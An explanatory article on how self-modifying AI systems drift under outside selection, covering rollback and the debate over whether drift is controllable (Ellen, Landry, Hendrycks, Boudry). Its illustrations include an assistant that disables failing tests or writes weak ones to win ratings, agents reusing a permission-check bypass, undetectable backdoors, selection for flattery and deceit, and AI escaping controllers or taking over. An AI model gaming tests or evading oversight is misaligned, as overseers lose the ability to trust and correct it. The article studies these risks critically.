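# Self-modifying learning systems under outside selection: how their code drifts and whether the drift can be controlled

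## What it means for code to be computed from inside and selected from outside

A self-modifying learning system is a computer system that uses its own experience to change its stored instructions, memory or parameters, or to write those of the version that will replace it. Douglas Lenat described an early example in 1983, a program called Eurisko that revised the rules of thumb it used to search. Twenty years later, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite would be an improvement. In *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) count both programs as forerunners of today's systems. Most current systems don't require proof, and instead try a change, measure the result and keep what scores well.

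Most such systems are now built around a large language model, a neural network trained on a large amount of text to produce text, including programs. An agent is a model connected to tools that let it act over many steps. When an agent keeps rewriting part of itself and outside conditions determine which rewrites survive, its code may drift from what its makers intended. The subject here is whether this happens and whether anyone can limit or undo it.

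"Code" here means any stored information that a machine executes or that shapes what the machine does. This includes ordinary programs, the written instructions (prompts) that steer a language model, saved memories, and the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A system modifies itself when it changes its own code or writes the code of its successor, the next version. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) calls an agent self-evolving only if the change comes from the agent's own experience and lasts beyond the task at hand, and the agent can start some of its learning itself. The survey also describes full autonomy, with no human involvement, as an aspiration rather than the norm.

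For example, a company might sell a coding assistant that consists of a language model and a file of instructions for it. The file covers which tests to run, when to ask before deleting something, and how much to explain. Each night the assistant reads the day's sessions and writes several new versions of the file. The next day the company serves these versions, along with the current one, to different customers, and in the evening it keeps the version they rated highest. The assistant follows that version when it writes the next night's proposals.

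In internal computation, a system turns its existing code and new inputs into new code, as the assistant does when it rewrites its code each night. In external selection, some versions of the code are kept, run or copied more than others because of what those versions do. Here the customers select among the versions the assistant produces, though they may not think of themselves as shaping software.

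Where the series goes depends on both the assistant's proposals and the customers' choices. Customers who want a terse, cautious assistant cannot choose one if none is offered. An assistant that wrote the same proposals on the first night would still develop differently if its raters were a bank's security staff instead of weekend hobbyists. The winning file also affects which sessions the assistant reads the following night and how it writes the next proposals, so each choice by the customers changes the options they have later.

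*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between an updater, which generates candidate changes, and an evaluator, the test or person whose assessment guides the choice among them. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adds a commitment step, in which the system writes the chosen change into its lasting state. Because this step is separate, a company can quarantine a winning version until someone has looked at it.

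The founder is the first version, which people usually write or check, and the incumbent is the version now running. A lineage consists of the founder and all its descendants, and an archive is a store of earlier versions with their scores. Fitness measures how much the world keeps or copies a version relative to the others, which is different from how useful the version is. For example, a version of the assistant that quietly switches off failing tests may have high fitness for weeks, because customers see a clean result and rate it highly before they discover the bug.

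A single lapse becomes a property of the lineage when later versions inherit it. Gong and colleagues illustrate this with two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses it once and retains nothing. The other saves it as a reusable skill, receives a high score for the task and uses it again in later work. A new model trained on records of that work may also pick up the habit.

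### The layers that can change

The coding assistant changes only its instruction file, but other systems change more. Chen and colleagues sort the changeable parts of an agent into model parameters, memory, tools and skills, and workflow, and *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) uses nearly the same division. For questions about drift, it helps to divide these parts a little more finely and to ask how easily an engineer can see what changed in each part and restore the old version.

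| Layer | What it would be in the coding assistant | Seeing what changed | Putting the old version back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Saved notes about a customer's project | Easy for one note, laborious for thousands | Easy for the note, harder for whatever the system derived from it |
| Prompts | The instruction file | Easy: compare two texts | Easy |
| Tools | A script that runs the tests | Readable, though its effects need testing | Easy while the other parts still fit it |
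| Scaffold | The ordinary program around the model that decides when to call it, retry or stop | Readable, but one edit can affect every other part | Easy to copy; the whole assembly then needs testing again |
| Weights | The model's learned numbers | Hard | Easy if the company kept a copy; removing one learned habit is hard |
| Training code | The program and data recipe that produce the next model | Readable, but its effects show only in the models it produces | Easy for the recipe; models already trained stay as they are |

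Real systems fall at different points in this table. In the comparison by Gao and colleagues, Mem0 changes only its memory and SPO only its prompts. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, changes its prompts, memory and tools. The Self-Challenging Agent changes its weights by setting itself programming problems, solving them, and training on its successful answers.

Wei and colleagues give ease of inspection as one reason for leaving the weights alone and revising only what surrounds them. Engineers can read instructions, memory records and programs directly and compare versions, whereas tracing a difference in behaviour to a difference between two sets of weights can take controlled experiments. But the same words can have different effects depending on where they are stored, and a line-by-line comparison of the text would not show this. Chen and colleagues give the example of a sentence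 that says to choose the fastest option for a user even at higher cost. On a web page, it is somebody's claim. Saved as a preference, it affects one user. As a workflow rule, it can steer many later tasks, and in the template for a tool's inputs, it may cause the system to spend money.

A system can also change the procedure it uses to make changes. For example, the assistant might be allowed to edit the instructions for writing its nightly proposals, or the checklist that a proposal must pass before any customer sees it. An unsafe habit in the ordinary instruction file does harm in the sessions that use the file, but a weakened checklist lets through unsafe habits of every kind on every later night. Gong and colleagues therefore want such edits approved by an authority that the edits cannot modify or replace.

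### Three meanings of drift

Drift generally means an unintended change in behaviour or goals that accumulates across versions. Writers use the word for at least three things, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

Random drift is change without a direction. If two versions of the instruction file are equally good and forty customers rate each, luck decides which one wins. The loser's wording is discarded, and the winner becomes the starting point for the next night. Over a year the file can change a lot even though customers never really preferred one version to another. Collecting more ratings slows the drift because luck then decides fewer of the comparisons.

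Selection can also push the code steadily in one direction. Suppose customers give slightly higher marks to an assistant that agrees with them. The effect may be too small to notice on any one night, but it points the same way every night, so the assistant gradually becomes more agreeable. Collecting more ratings makes this worse, because the flattering version is then selected more reliably. More generally, according to Chen and colleagues, a selection rule that omits a relevant constraint can retain updates whose safety assumptions do not carry over to new settings. They call this a possible source of drift and do not claim that usefulness and safety must conflict.

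To distinguish random drift from pressure by customers, the company could run ten copies of the whole arrangement from the same founder. Random drift would change the copies in different directions, while pressure from customers would move most of them in the same direction. But a shared direction could also come from inside, for example if the assistant tends to lengthen its instructions with every rewrite. Gong and colleagues therefore propose keeping the rejected candidates and comparing the average risk of all proposals with the average risk of those that survived. Suppose two equally weighted proposals take harmful actions in 10% and 30% of trials, an average of 20%. If the evaluator always picks the riskier one, selection has added ten percentage points.

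The third meaning concerns the system's goals, meaning what its choices reliably bring about across many situations. Gong and colleagues use the term intent drift for successive updates shifting an agent's working priorities away from its intended goals or constraints. For example, the founder's instructions might be to produce working software and treat ratings as a sign of success, while the file after three hundred nights amounts to instructions for securing a good rating. Both files produce the same behaviour on most days, but not when there is a bug that the customer is unlikely to find. So goals can change with little visible change in behaviour. Behaviour can also change considerably without a change in goals, as when the assistant learns a new programming language. Either luck or selection could change the goals.

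A change in customers also complicates the measurement of all three. If the company moves into a new market and the ratings climb, the assistant may have improved, or the new customers may be more generous. Gong and colleagues suggest rescoring saved versions with both the old and the new evaluator under identical conditions. Any difference between an unchanged version's two scores must then come from the change in evaluator.

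### Bounding drift and reversing it

Bounding drift means keeping behaviour within stated limits while the code keeps changing. A useful bound specifies a behaviour, a limit and a period. For the coding assistant, a bound might be that no version over the coming year will delete files without permission in more than one session in ten thousand. Everything else can change by any amount, so the company need not care whether version 300 resembles the founder in style.

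Small losses allowed at each revision can add up to a large one. Wei and colleagues consider a rule under which no revision may worsen performance on an older set of tasks by more than a fixed allowance, and show that the total loss is then at most the sum of the allowances. An allowance of a tenth of a percentage point per night therefore permits a loss of up to 36.5 points over 365 nights. The company could instead compare every proposal with the founder and cap the total difference, which stops the allowances from adding up. Under either rule, somebody has to check that the limit holds in practice. Wei and colleagues assume the allowances rather than deriving them from the way the system learns.

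Reversing drift means restoring an earlier behaviour after it has been lost. The obvious method is rollback, in which the company replaces the current version with an earlier one. The ability to reverse drift is independent of the ability to bound it. A company that archives every instruction file but never tests for unauthorised deletions can reverse a great deal of drift without bounding any of it. If a robot stays within its force limits but its owner discards every old version, its drift is bounded but can't be reversed by rollback.

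Rollback restores a program's code but not the environment it ran in, and behaviour depends on both. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) constructs an example. The original program, or founder, checks for permission before every protected action. To save time, a revised version stores the answer and checks again only when the version number on the user's access token changes. It passes every test. Then the service begins to let permission depend on a grant from higher up, which an administrator can revoke without changing that number. The revised program keeps acting after the grant is revoked, so restoring it because of its perfect test record would install a fault. The founder remained correct in these experiments, but that result may not hold for other founders or other rule changes.

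Zhang and colleagues therefore use what they call validated rollback, in which the system returns only to an archived version that passes the current tests and pauses if none does. In a separate trial, a rule change invalidated every stored version, and the system had to stop until it produced a repair that passed.

Restoring old code also leaves the work of later versions in place. The coding assistant has spent months writing into customers' projects, and the restored version must now read and extend programs that later versions wrote. The same difficulty appears on a smaller scale inside the system. Wei and colleagues observe that recovery has to cover the skills, memories and caches that the system derived from the bad version as well as the tracked files. Some effects are not stored in files at all. Rolling back a robot's software does not mend a worn part or an injury, and correcting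 a clinical system cannot recover a treatment window that a patient has missed. Gong and colleagues give the example of a power grid, where reverting an unsafe control policy does not by itself stop a cascade of failures already under way.

Recovery is therefore harder to prove than failure, as Chen and colleagues note. One successful attack shows that a system is vulnerable, but a claim that it has recovered has to cover every place from which the bad influence could act again.

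### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Some of the evidence comes from reasoning alone. Informal argument can identify a mechanism, such as customers rewarding flattery, and expose the assumptions it needs. Some writers go further and argue that no controller could contain such drift for ever. Such arguments seldom give a rate, which matters because drift that takes a million years calls for a different response from drift that takes a month. Mathematical models can give rates, but only under their own assumptions. Proofs about an idealised agent give the firmest conclusions, but they don't apply where a real system departs from the ideal. Comparison with biology draws on a very long record of what selection has done to living things. It can show what selection is capable of, but not whether software, which a machine can copy exactly and revise with foresight, behaves the same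 way.

Experiments let researchers intervene. With small self-modifying programs, they can repeat runs of many generations from the same starting point and count how often a result recurs, but these programs are very different from anything a company would sell. Experiments with language-model agents are closer to real products but usually cover fewer generations and depend heavily on the tests that the experimenters chose. Observing actual AI development is more realistic, but companies change many things at once and rarely keep an unchanged copy running for comparison.

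Without a frozen copy for comparison, worsening scores do not show that self-modification caused the decline. Gong and colleagues describe a test that would show this, in which two matched systems take the same tests while one keeps revising itself and the other stays frozen. To show that a bad influence persists, the experimenter must also remove its original source and see whether the behaviour continues. Recovery takes longer to establish because the repaired system must resume changing itself before the experimenter can see whether the failure returns.

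## The argument that such drift cannot be controlled

The most sweeping claim about drift is that nothing could keep it within safe limits permanently, not even a machine far more capable than its makers. Remmelt Ellen, a research coordinator at AI Safety Camp, defends this claim in the essay *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'*, which draws on the reasoning of his mentor, the systems theorist Forrest Landry. Will Petillo wrote a shorter account with Ellen's help. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* asks whether an AI that starts out aligned, meaning it has been given goals compatible with what people want, would keep producing results that people could live with.

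These writings differ in how much they claim. Petillo tries to show only that the argument is plausible. The introduction to a series of posts on the theory, *Substrate Needs Convergence*, goes further and states that a lasting, self-sufficient machine ecosystem can't be made compatible with biological life even in principle, so the only safe course is not to build one. The reasoning in both is informal and starts from how machines learn, wear out and affect their surroundings. No experiment supports it.

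### The system in question

Ellen writes about what he calls fully autonomous AI, which maintains and reproduces its own code and hardware without people. The coding assistant described earlier is not one, because people make its chips, pay for its electricity and decide whether to keep it. A fully autonomous AI would have to run the mines, refineries, chip factories, power stations and data centres it depends on. Ellen doesn't expect one in the next few years. He also mentions Igor Krawczuk's argument that companies may never build one, because the supply chains would cost too much, an owner can't lay off machines in a downturn, and human workers are unusually good at coping with surprises.

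Ellen uses "code" much more broadly than an engineer would. He includes any stable physical arrangement in the hardware that can affect the world, even small differences between two chips of the same design. He does so because, when machines build machines, a quirk in a sensor or a robot arm can influence which parts the factories make next.

Such a system would learn in two ways, which Ellen calls explicit learning (internal computation) and implicit learning (external selection). External selection can favour some code whether or not any program has detected this. Suppose two data centres run different cooling routines, and one routine happens to keep its machines working two years longer. If new centres copy their settings from whichever old ones are still running, that routine becomes more common, although nothing in the system compared the two.

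### The premises

The argument can be condensed into six premises and a conclusion:

1. A fully autonomous AI must keep learning and keep replacing its parts, because its surroundings change and hardware wears out.
2. Learning and manufacture never stop producing variants. Some variants are better than others at maintaining and reproducing the hardware that holds them, and these become more common.
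3. Keeping the results safe for people requires a controller that senses the world, models it, simulates what will happen, compares the forecast with a standard and acts to correct any departure.
4. A controller can do this for only a small share of the system's effects.
5. Selection acts on all of the effects, so it spreads the variants whose harmful effects the controller misses.
6. The conditions that best maintain and reproduce machines are mostly conditions in which people cannot live.
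7. Therefore the system will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for people, whatever goals its makers gave it.

The main question is whether selection outruns the controller, as premises 4 and 5 imply. Petillo makes this a separate step, claiming that an AI would need more control to preserve its values than is possible. He says that proving this is beyond the scope of his post. When a reader asked where the proof was, Ellen did not supply one. He answered that people would first have to spend time on the shape of the argument, and he listed what they should examine.

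### Whether a single system would evolve

A commenter on *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* objected that evolution normally involves a population whose members compete, while a single AI in charge of everything might seem to have no competitors. The commenter added that a feedback loop between a system and the world need not amount to evolution. On this view, a secure superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could update its predictions without changing its priorities, and would make deeper changes only by choice.

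Ellen replies that even a single AI is a population of parts. Its code is stored in many places, its parts differ, and each part must eventually be replaced by one that other parts make. He argues that anyone who denies that evolution would occur must assume that none of quadrillions of variants ever had any advantage over the others. Dan Hendrycks, who argues that natural selection would make AI agents selfish, relies on the same three conditions of variation, retention and unequal success.

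Ellen is right that exact equality among so many variants is hard to believe, but a difference in survival produces lasting change only if later parts inherit it. If a chip has a flaw that happens to make it last longer, and the factory keeps building chips from the original design, the flaw disappears with the chip. It would spread only if the chip influenced production in a way that repeated the flaw. Ellen says hardware would influence production this way, but he doesn't estimate how often or how faithfully. Most small manufacturing differences might never be passed on.

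The case is easier to make for software. Another commenter pointed out that computers already copy programs perfectly an enormous number of times a day without any evolution. But perfect copying removes only the variation that comes from copying errors. In Ellen's account, most new variants come from learning. Likewise, the coding assistant writes new versions of its instruction file every night, and would do so even if every copy were perfect.

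### What a controller can follow

Ellen finds a limit at each step of control. Sensors can't register the world in microscopic detail. A model has to leave things out to fit in the available storage. Simulations go wrong because small disturbances can grow into large ones. Comparing the forecast with a standard requires a definition of error, which is hard to write for something as broad as human survival. The controller's corrections reach only some of what it would need to change. Ellen adds that these losses multiply. If each of the five steps properly handled 90% of the effects that reached it, only about 59% would make it through all five.

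His test is whether anyone could soundly guarantee an acceptably low ceiling on the chance that the AI causes human extinction over a long period, such as 500 years. This test doesn't demand perfection, so, as he acknowledges, the fact that control is always incomplete doesn't by itself settle whether the test can be met. The available control has to be at least as great as the control required.

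Whether the drift can be controlled depends partly on how errors behave. Petillo contrasts a gas in a closed container with three bodies orbiting one another. Nobody can track every molecule of the gas, but the molecules' motions average out, so its pressure is easy to predict. With the three bodies, a tiny error in measuring their positions grows until the forecast is useless. Petillo suggests, as an intuition, that an AI acting on the whole world would face something closer to the second case. But much engineering works by keeping a system in the predictable case, or by measuring often enough to correct errors before they grow. A thermostat, for example, can keep a room warm without predicting when someone will open a window.

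Ellen also appeals to limits on computation. The only way to find out what some programs will do is to run them. Rice's theorem sets a related limit on what any general procedure can decide about every program. But a designer doesn't have to cope with every possible program and could restrict the AI to code whose behaviour stays within known bounds. Ellen answers that such code would "arguably" be too rigid for the AI to survive unaided in a messy world. A commenter accepted that there is a trade-off between predictability and adaptability, and asked at what point it becomes a real constraint. The argument works only if every system that is adaptable enough is too unpredictable to control, and Ellen has not shown this.

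One reader of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* objected that people, despite their limitations, run complicated systems at very low failure rates. They operate below the maximum difficulty and use backups, so that small errors cancel instead of building up, and a more intelligent operator should be better at this. Landry answered with the example of the Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight. Boeing and its regulator had procedures that should have prevented it, and had increased their scrutiny after two earlier crashes, yet somebody apparently left out some bolts and nobody noticed. He argues that failures come from wherever nobody thought to look, and that an AI that keeps learning will keep creating more such places.

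The example shows that good control sometimes fails, but not that failures become more frequent as a system grows or that they add up to a catastrophe. Landry grants that control usually works and that more intelligence usually improves it. He has a stronger point about the difference between aviation and extinction. Engineers learned to make aircraft safe partly by investigating crashes, but nobody could learn from an accident that killed everyone.

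### Why the missed effects would be the ones that spread

If a controller removes every variant it recognises as harmful, the only harmful variants left are those it fails to recognise. Any of these that also help their hardware to persist will then spread. In the coding assistant, a check that rejected any instruction file telling the assistant to switch off failing tests would still allow a file that led it to write tests too weak to fail. If customers liked the clean results, the second file would spread.

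Ellen adds that a variant can do harm by redirecting abilities the system already has, without building a new one from nothing. He compares this to *Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite that reproduces in cats. It alters parts of an infected rat's brain so that the smell of cat urine attracts the rat, which then approaches the cat and is eaten. The parasite can't navigate, so it uses the rat's ability to do so. Ellen says that 30% of people are infected and takes this as evidence that superior intelligence doesn't protect a host from small invaders.

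He then points out a flaw in his own comparison. The variants he has in mind may benefit the machines that carry them, as healthy gut bacteria benefit a person. In that case the people trying to restrain the AI resemble parasites, because their restraints use resources and reduce its ability to spread. Selection favoured the human immune system because people with better defences left more descendants, but Ellen expects it to remove a safety system that protects people at the machines' expense.

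This last step assumes that restraint always puts the machines at a disadvantage and that nothing offsets it. While people still decide which systems to run, an AI that respects their limits may be copied more often than one that doesn't. Ellen's definition excludes this situation by supposing that the AI no longer needs people. Even then, if a controller inside the system allocated power and spare parts, components that obeyed it would outlast those that didn't. Ellen would have to show that components could escape this selection pressure too, which again depends on the limits of the controller.

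A harmful variant can have a selective advantage and still decline if the controller removes enough of its copies. Suppose a rare variant leaves 3% more copies than its rivals in each round. It declines if the controller finds and deletes more than about 2.9% of its copies per round, because 1.03 multiplied by 0.97 is slightly less than one. With an advantage of 50%, the controller would have to delete over a third. If the variant is software, finding one copy may be enough to identify and delete all the others.

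Ellen's argument therefore depends on the variants that the controller cannot detect, for which the removal rate is zero. Such variants may well exist. He cites backdoors in neural networks, which stay hidden until a particular input triggers them and can be computationally infeasible to find. But in his example a hacker plants the backdoor deliberately. It is unknown how often undirected selection would produce something equally well hidden, helpful to the hardware and deadly to people, or how long it would stay hidden once its effects began to grow.

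### Error correction, a fixed core and the regress of controllers

The most concrete proposal for resisting drift is to keep a copy of the code that never changes. Computers can store information very reliably by comparing several copies and taking the majority. If each of three copies had an independent one-in-a-million chance of error in a given place, the chance that two or more were wrong there would be about three in a trillion. A commenter on *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* proposed using this redundancy to keep the controller itself from changing. A fixed core would hold the AI's goals, while everything the core managed could keep learning and adapting. Another critic of the theory suggested a large population of copies that keep inspecting one another and shut down any copy that differs.

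Ellen accepts that this method works for bits, because when a cosmic ray flips a bit, the stored copy shows what it should have been. He denies that the method works for behaviour, because nobody has a stored copy of the right behaviour for circumstances that have not yet arisen. Even in an unchanging program, a list of forbidden words can't distinguish a harmless use of "kill" from a threat, since the meaning depends on context. In a network that has learned from data, a fault may have no effect until a particular input triggers it. In a self-sustaining industrial system, the fault may arise from the way mines, factories and software affect one another rather than from any one program.

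This reply is partly right. The access-control program built by Zhang and colleagues kept its code unchanged and still became unsafe when the rules around it changed. But the objection was about goals, and a fixed copy of the goals helps more than Ellen allows. The controller can measure new behaviour against an unchanged statement of what the AI should protect, so small departures needn't become the starting point for larger ones. The remaining danger is that the parts that interpret the goals or report on the world will change, leaving the fixed core to work from wrong interpretations or reports. That danger is real, but it is narrower than the claim that all goals must give way to reproduction.

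The commenter also argued that if selection eliminates every goal except survival, no long-lived, adaptable machine could keep any other purpose, harmless or harmful. That conclusion is not contradictory, but it is much broader than one about AI safety and would need correspondingly stronger support.

Ellen argues separately that controllers would need controllers of their own. To keep up with a fully autonomous AI, he reasons, a controller would have to run on similar hardware and keep learning, and it would have to maintain itself to last as long as the AI. It would then be a fully autonomous AI itself, or would merge with the existing one, and would need another controller to keep it safe, and so on without end. He notes a related regress in error correction, where each corrector needs another to correct it.

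The regress follows only if each controller has to be as changeable and as independent as the system below it. A fixed core is meant to stop the regress by letting the controller learn facts without changing its goals or its checking procedure. Several controllers could also check one another, though they might all miss the same problems. Ellen's case against these arrangements again depends on whether a mostly fixed controller could understand a changing system well enough, and the regress gives no independent reason to think that it couldn't.

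Another reader asked why an AI that cared about people would not foresee all this and shut itself down, as a villager bitten by a werewolf might kill himself before the full moon. Landry objected that the AI would have to stay aligned until it reached this conclusion, and care about nothing else enough to keep running. Petillo thought timing would matter. An AI still confined to a laboratory might only have to persuade its operators not to proceed, but if it had spread across the world, its attempt to shut down could favour the components that were hardest to switch off. If an early shutdown is possible, building such an AI need not end in extinction, and the argument's conclusion holds only for systems that keep running.

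### Conditions that suit machines

Ellen and Landry call the last part of the argument substrate-needs convergence. A substrate is the physical material a thing is made of, and they claim that selection drives machines towards whatever conditions their material needs. This requires no plan. Parts whose effects happen to bring about more parts become more common, and their combined effects reshape the environment. The better-known idea of instrumental convergence does involve a plan, since it holds that an AI with almost any goal would plan to acquire resources because they are useful.

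Machines and people do need different things. Ellen cites silicon production, which involves temperatures of about 1400 °C. Chip factories also use chemicals that would kill a person, and finished hardware tolerates a wider range of temperatures and pressures than a human body. Petillo adds that people have a reason to stop short of ruining the environment, because they would die with it, while a self-sufficient machine population would survive.

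Yet people already live near furnaces and chip factories, because the lethal conditions are inside the walls. Machines may need such conditions where they are made, but that does not imply that the whole planet must have them. That conclusion also requires the machines to expand without limit, or at least until little is left for anyone else. Ellen gives competition as a second reason. Atoms and energy that go to people do not go to machines, so selection favours code that diverts them. This argument is more general than the one about temperatures, since it would apply even if machines and people needed the same temperatures.

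Some critics suggest that the machines could expand elsewhere in the solar system or leave part of the Earth alone. Ellen answers that a population doesn't decide collectively to leave. Some components might go, but those that stayed would have the nearby resources to themselves and would multiply. Petillo says sceptics must explain why selection, which acts on every component at all times, would stop at the boundary of a spared part of the Earth. One explanation is that the controller enforces the boundary, and another might be that expanding into poor territory takes too many resources. Neither is certain to hold forever, but placing the burden of proof on sceptics provides no evidence of how long they would hold.

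### How long it would take

One commenter on Ellen's essay granted that a very large system, given an extremely long time, would end up devoted to its own propagation. But the commenter expected selection to be so weak, and a superintelligent AI so good at correcting errors, that the effect might not be measurable before the sun dies. If so, Ellen could be right about where the process ends, but that conclusion would have no practical importance.

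Ellen replies that artificial evolution would take far less than the 3.4 billion years life needed to produce a species able to wipe out humanity. A fully autonomous AI, he argues, would start with abilities acquired from people, copy software in milliseconds, reproduce hardware in weeks, and act on the world faster than people do. He also expects machines to change the Earth in larger steps, because its current conditions are far from ideal for them. He concludes that human extinction would take at most hundreds of years.

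The factors make rapid change credible, but most of them speed up the controller too. For example, a correction can travel between machines as quickly as the fault it is meant to repair. Ellen's conclusion depends on the difference between the speed of change and the speed of control, which none of these factors determines.

The essay contains one calculated rate of selection, which Ellen quotes in order to dispute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, calculated in 2007 that a gene with a 3% advantage would take an average of 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. Ellen objects that advantages change with circumstances and that software can spread between existing machines without waiting for a new generation. At 25 years per generation, 768 generations take about 19,000 years, but at one day per round of copying, 768 rounds take about two years. The calculation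 covers only a single variant spreading unopposed, so it doesn't show how long a series of variants would need to get past a working controller and make the Earth uninhabitable.

Ellen supports the figure of hundreds of years with a trend in the energy used by technology, which he says has followed an exponential curve fairly closely for about a thousand years. If the trend continued, waste heat would make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years. The extrapolation doesn't include self-modification, selection or control, so it would give the same date for a civilisation that had never built an AI. It also assumes that energy use keeps growing while the heat destroys the technology that uses the energy. At most it shows that exponential growth on one planet has to stop within centuries, not that control would fail because of evolution in that time.

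Ellen acknowledges the gap, writing that calculating actual rates for fully autonomous AI is "above my paygrade". Landry and Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the long-term future, had planned to work through some of the reasoning at a workshop, but other discussions took up the time.

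## What evolutionary biology suggests, and where the comparison is disputed

The central mechanism in Ellen's argument, natural selection, comes from biology. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety applied it to AI at length in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that competition between companies and between armed forces may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, he concludes, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

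An agent is selfish in this sense if its behaviour spreads its own information, often at the expense of others, whatever it intends. A cuckoo, for example, lays its eggs in other birds' nests without malice. By the same definition, Hendrycks writes, an AI that takes over a person's job is often behaving selfishly. A selfish AI is therefore not necessarily dangerous, and his case for danger also depends on his claim that competition rewards deceit and weak scruples. He imagines some companies telling their agents not to get caught breaking the law, while others tell theirs never to break it. The first group of agents has more options and tends to do better, so other companies copy their design.

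### Whether AI systems meet the conditions

Hendrycks uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants must spread faster than others. The coding assistant meets all three, since its nightly proposals differ, build on the previous winner and compete for ratings.

*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* (2022) sets a stricter test. It holds that computers can't evolve to succeed humans until they can copy themselves completely without human help, and that a program improving itself is not replicating. Hendrycks sets a much looser one. In his account, even a model trained from scratch retains something, because engineers reuse the designs and data that worked before. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*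 (2026) goes further and offers simulations as a proof of concept that selection can change a population whose members never reproduce.

The looser test is the one that matters for drift, because the assistant's instructions can change beyond recognition in a year even though the company does all the copying. Who does the copying still affects which changes spread.

Hendrycks also cites the Price equation, a general description of how a trait changes in a population. If z is the trait, w is the number of copies a version leaves, and a bar marks an average, then:

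Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

The first term measures external selection, the tendency of versions with more of the trait to leave more copies. The second measures how much the trait changes between a version and its successors, which can result from internal computation. Suppose two versions of the assistant are equally common. One gives in to the customer in 60% of disagreements and the other in 40%, so the average is 50%. If the company makes three copies of the first and one of the second, selection raises the average to 55%. If the assistant's own rewriting then lowers every copy's rate by two points, the average falls to 53%.

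The equation holds for any population because it only divides up a change that has already happened. It can't predict how many copies the next version will get. Similarly, Lewontin's conditions show that selection can act on AI systems, but not what it favours or how fast it acts.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 two evolutionary biologists, Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry, and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the journal PNAS. It is an opinion paper that draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment. It distinguishes two scenarios by what determines which systems reproduce. In the breeder scenario, people set the standard of success and control reproduction. In the ecosystem scenario, an open environment selects which systems reproduce, and human control erodes.

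Much current work is breeding. The examples in The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* include Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, which improve a language model's instructions by repeated variation and selection, and AutoML-Zero, which evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations until they rediscovered core ideas in machine learning. The article's example for the ecosystem scenario is digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. Parasites and cheats appear among these programs without anyone designing them.

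*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, summarises the reasons for expecting AI to evolve faster than organisms. Software can pass on what it has learned. Children aren't born speaking a language their mother learned, but if the coding assistant works out how to handle an unfamiliar database and saves the method, every later version starts with it. Software can also change by design. Mutations arise without regard to what an organism needs, so a population may wait a long time for a useful one, whereas a program can read an error report, find the fault and write a repair. Engineers can also transfer improvements between lineages by merging the weights of two models or attaching an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes what a model does.

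Hendrycks also points to the number of generations, and imagines AIs modifying themselves thousands of times an hour. But evolution also requires selection, which can be slower. If the coding assistant writes a thousand candidates an hour and customers need a day to rate them, the company gets one round of selection a day. An automatic test could keep up, though selection would then favour whatever the test measures. The comparison with biology is also weaker when changes are designed. Organisms became selfish over many rounds of blind variation and selection, while a designed change reflects the aims and mistakes of whatever wrote it.

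Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want to restrict replication, treat variants of a model as genetic material, and change the pressures on AI so that deception brings no advantage. Above all, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want humans to keep "absolute and complete" central control over the reproduction of AI systems. They reason that imperfect control selects most strongly for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

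The antibiotic example shows how partial control can get worse over time, but it doesn't prove that only perfect control works. Vaccination eradicated smallpox without reaching everybody, because each case eventually led to fewer than one new case on average. But smallpox is the only human infectious disease ever eradicated, and the philosopher Maarten Boudry, a critic of the paper, cites this in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* as a sign of how hard evolving pests are to eliminate.

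### Why breeders usually get tame animals

Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich had already answered Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), where they compare AI development to domestication. Boudry applied the comparison to *Evolvable AI* in a PNAS commentary, *Domesticated, not feral* (2026), which condenses his longer essay. He accepts that controlled breeding and evolution in the wild both meet Lewontin's conditions, but argues that selfishness comes from blind selection and that people are not selecting AI blindly.

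Breeders decide which animals have offspring. Boudry explains in an essay for Human Progress that owners usually put down a dog that attacks people, or at least don't breed from it. Dogs that are aggressive towards people therefore leave fewer descendants, although the same aggression might help a wild animal defend its food. Boudry sees similar pressure on AI from companies, regulators and consumers, who want obedient and helpful systems. He thinks this pressure is strong enough to have made the systems annoyingly cautious and flattering. But if the makers wanted honest advice, flattery is itself a form of drift, so a tame system can still depart from their intentions.

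Breeding stops producing tameness if breeders want something else, as when some bred pit bulls and rottweilers for aggression against other animals. It can also fail if breeders can't see the fault they want to remove, if the trait they value makes the animal harder to control, or if they no longer decide which animals reproduce.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry*, among other things, that people will have to judge increasingly complex AI by its outward behaviour, which limits testing for rare catastrophic failures. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders always worked this way, choosing dogs by their visible traits for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. That is true, but a dog breeder can tolerate a very rare fault more easily than an AI company can. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its real failure rate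 could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. That rate would mean about 3,000 failures in a million uses, and every copy of the model would share the fault.

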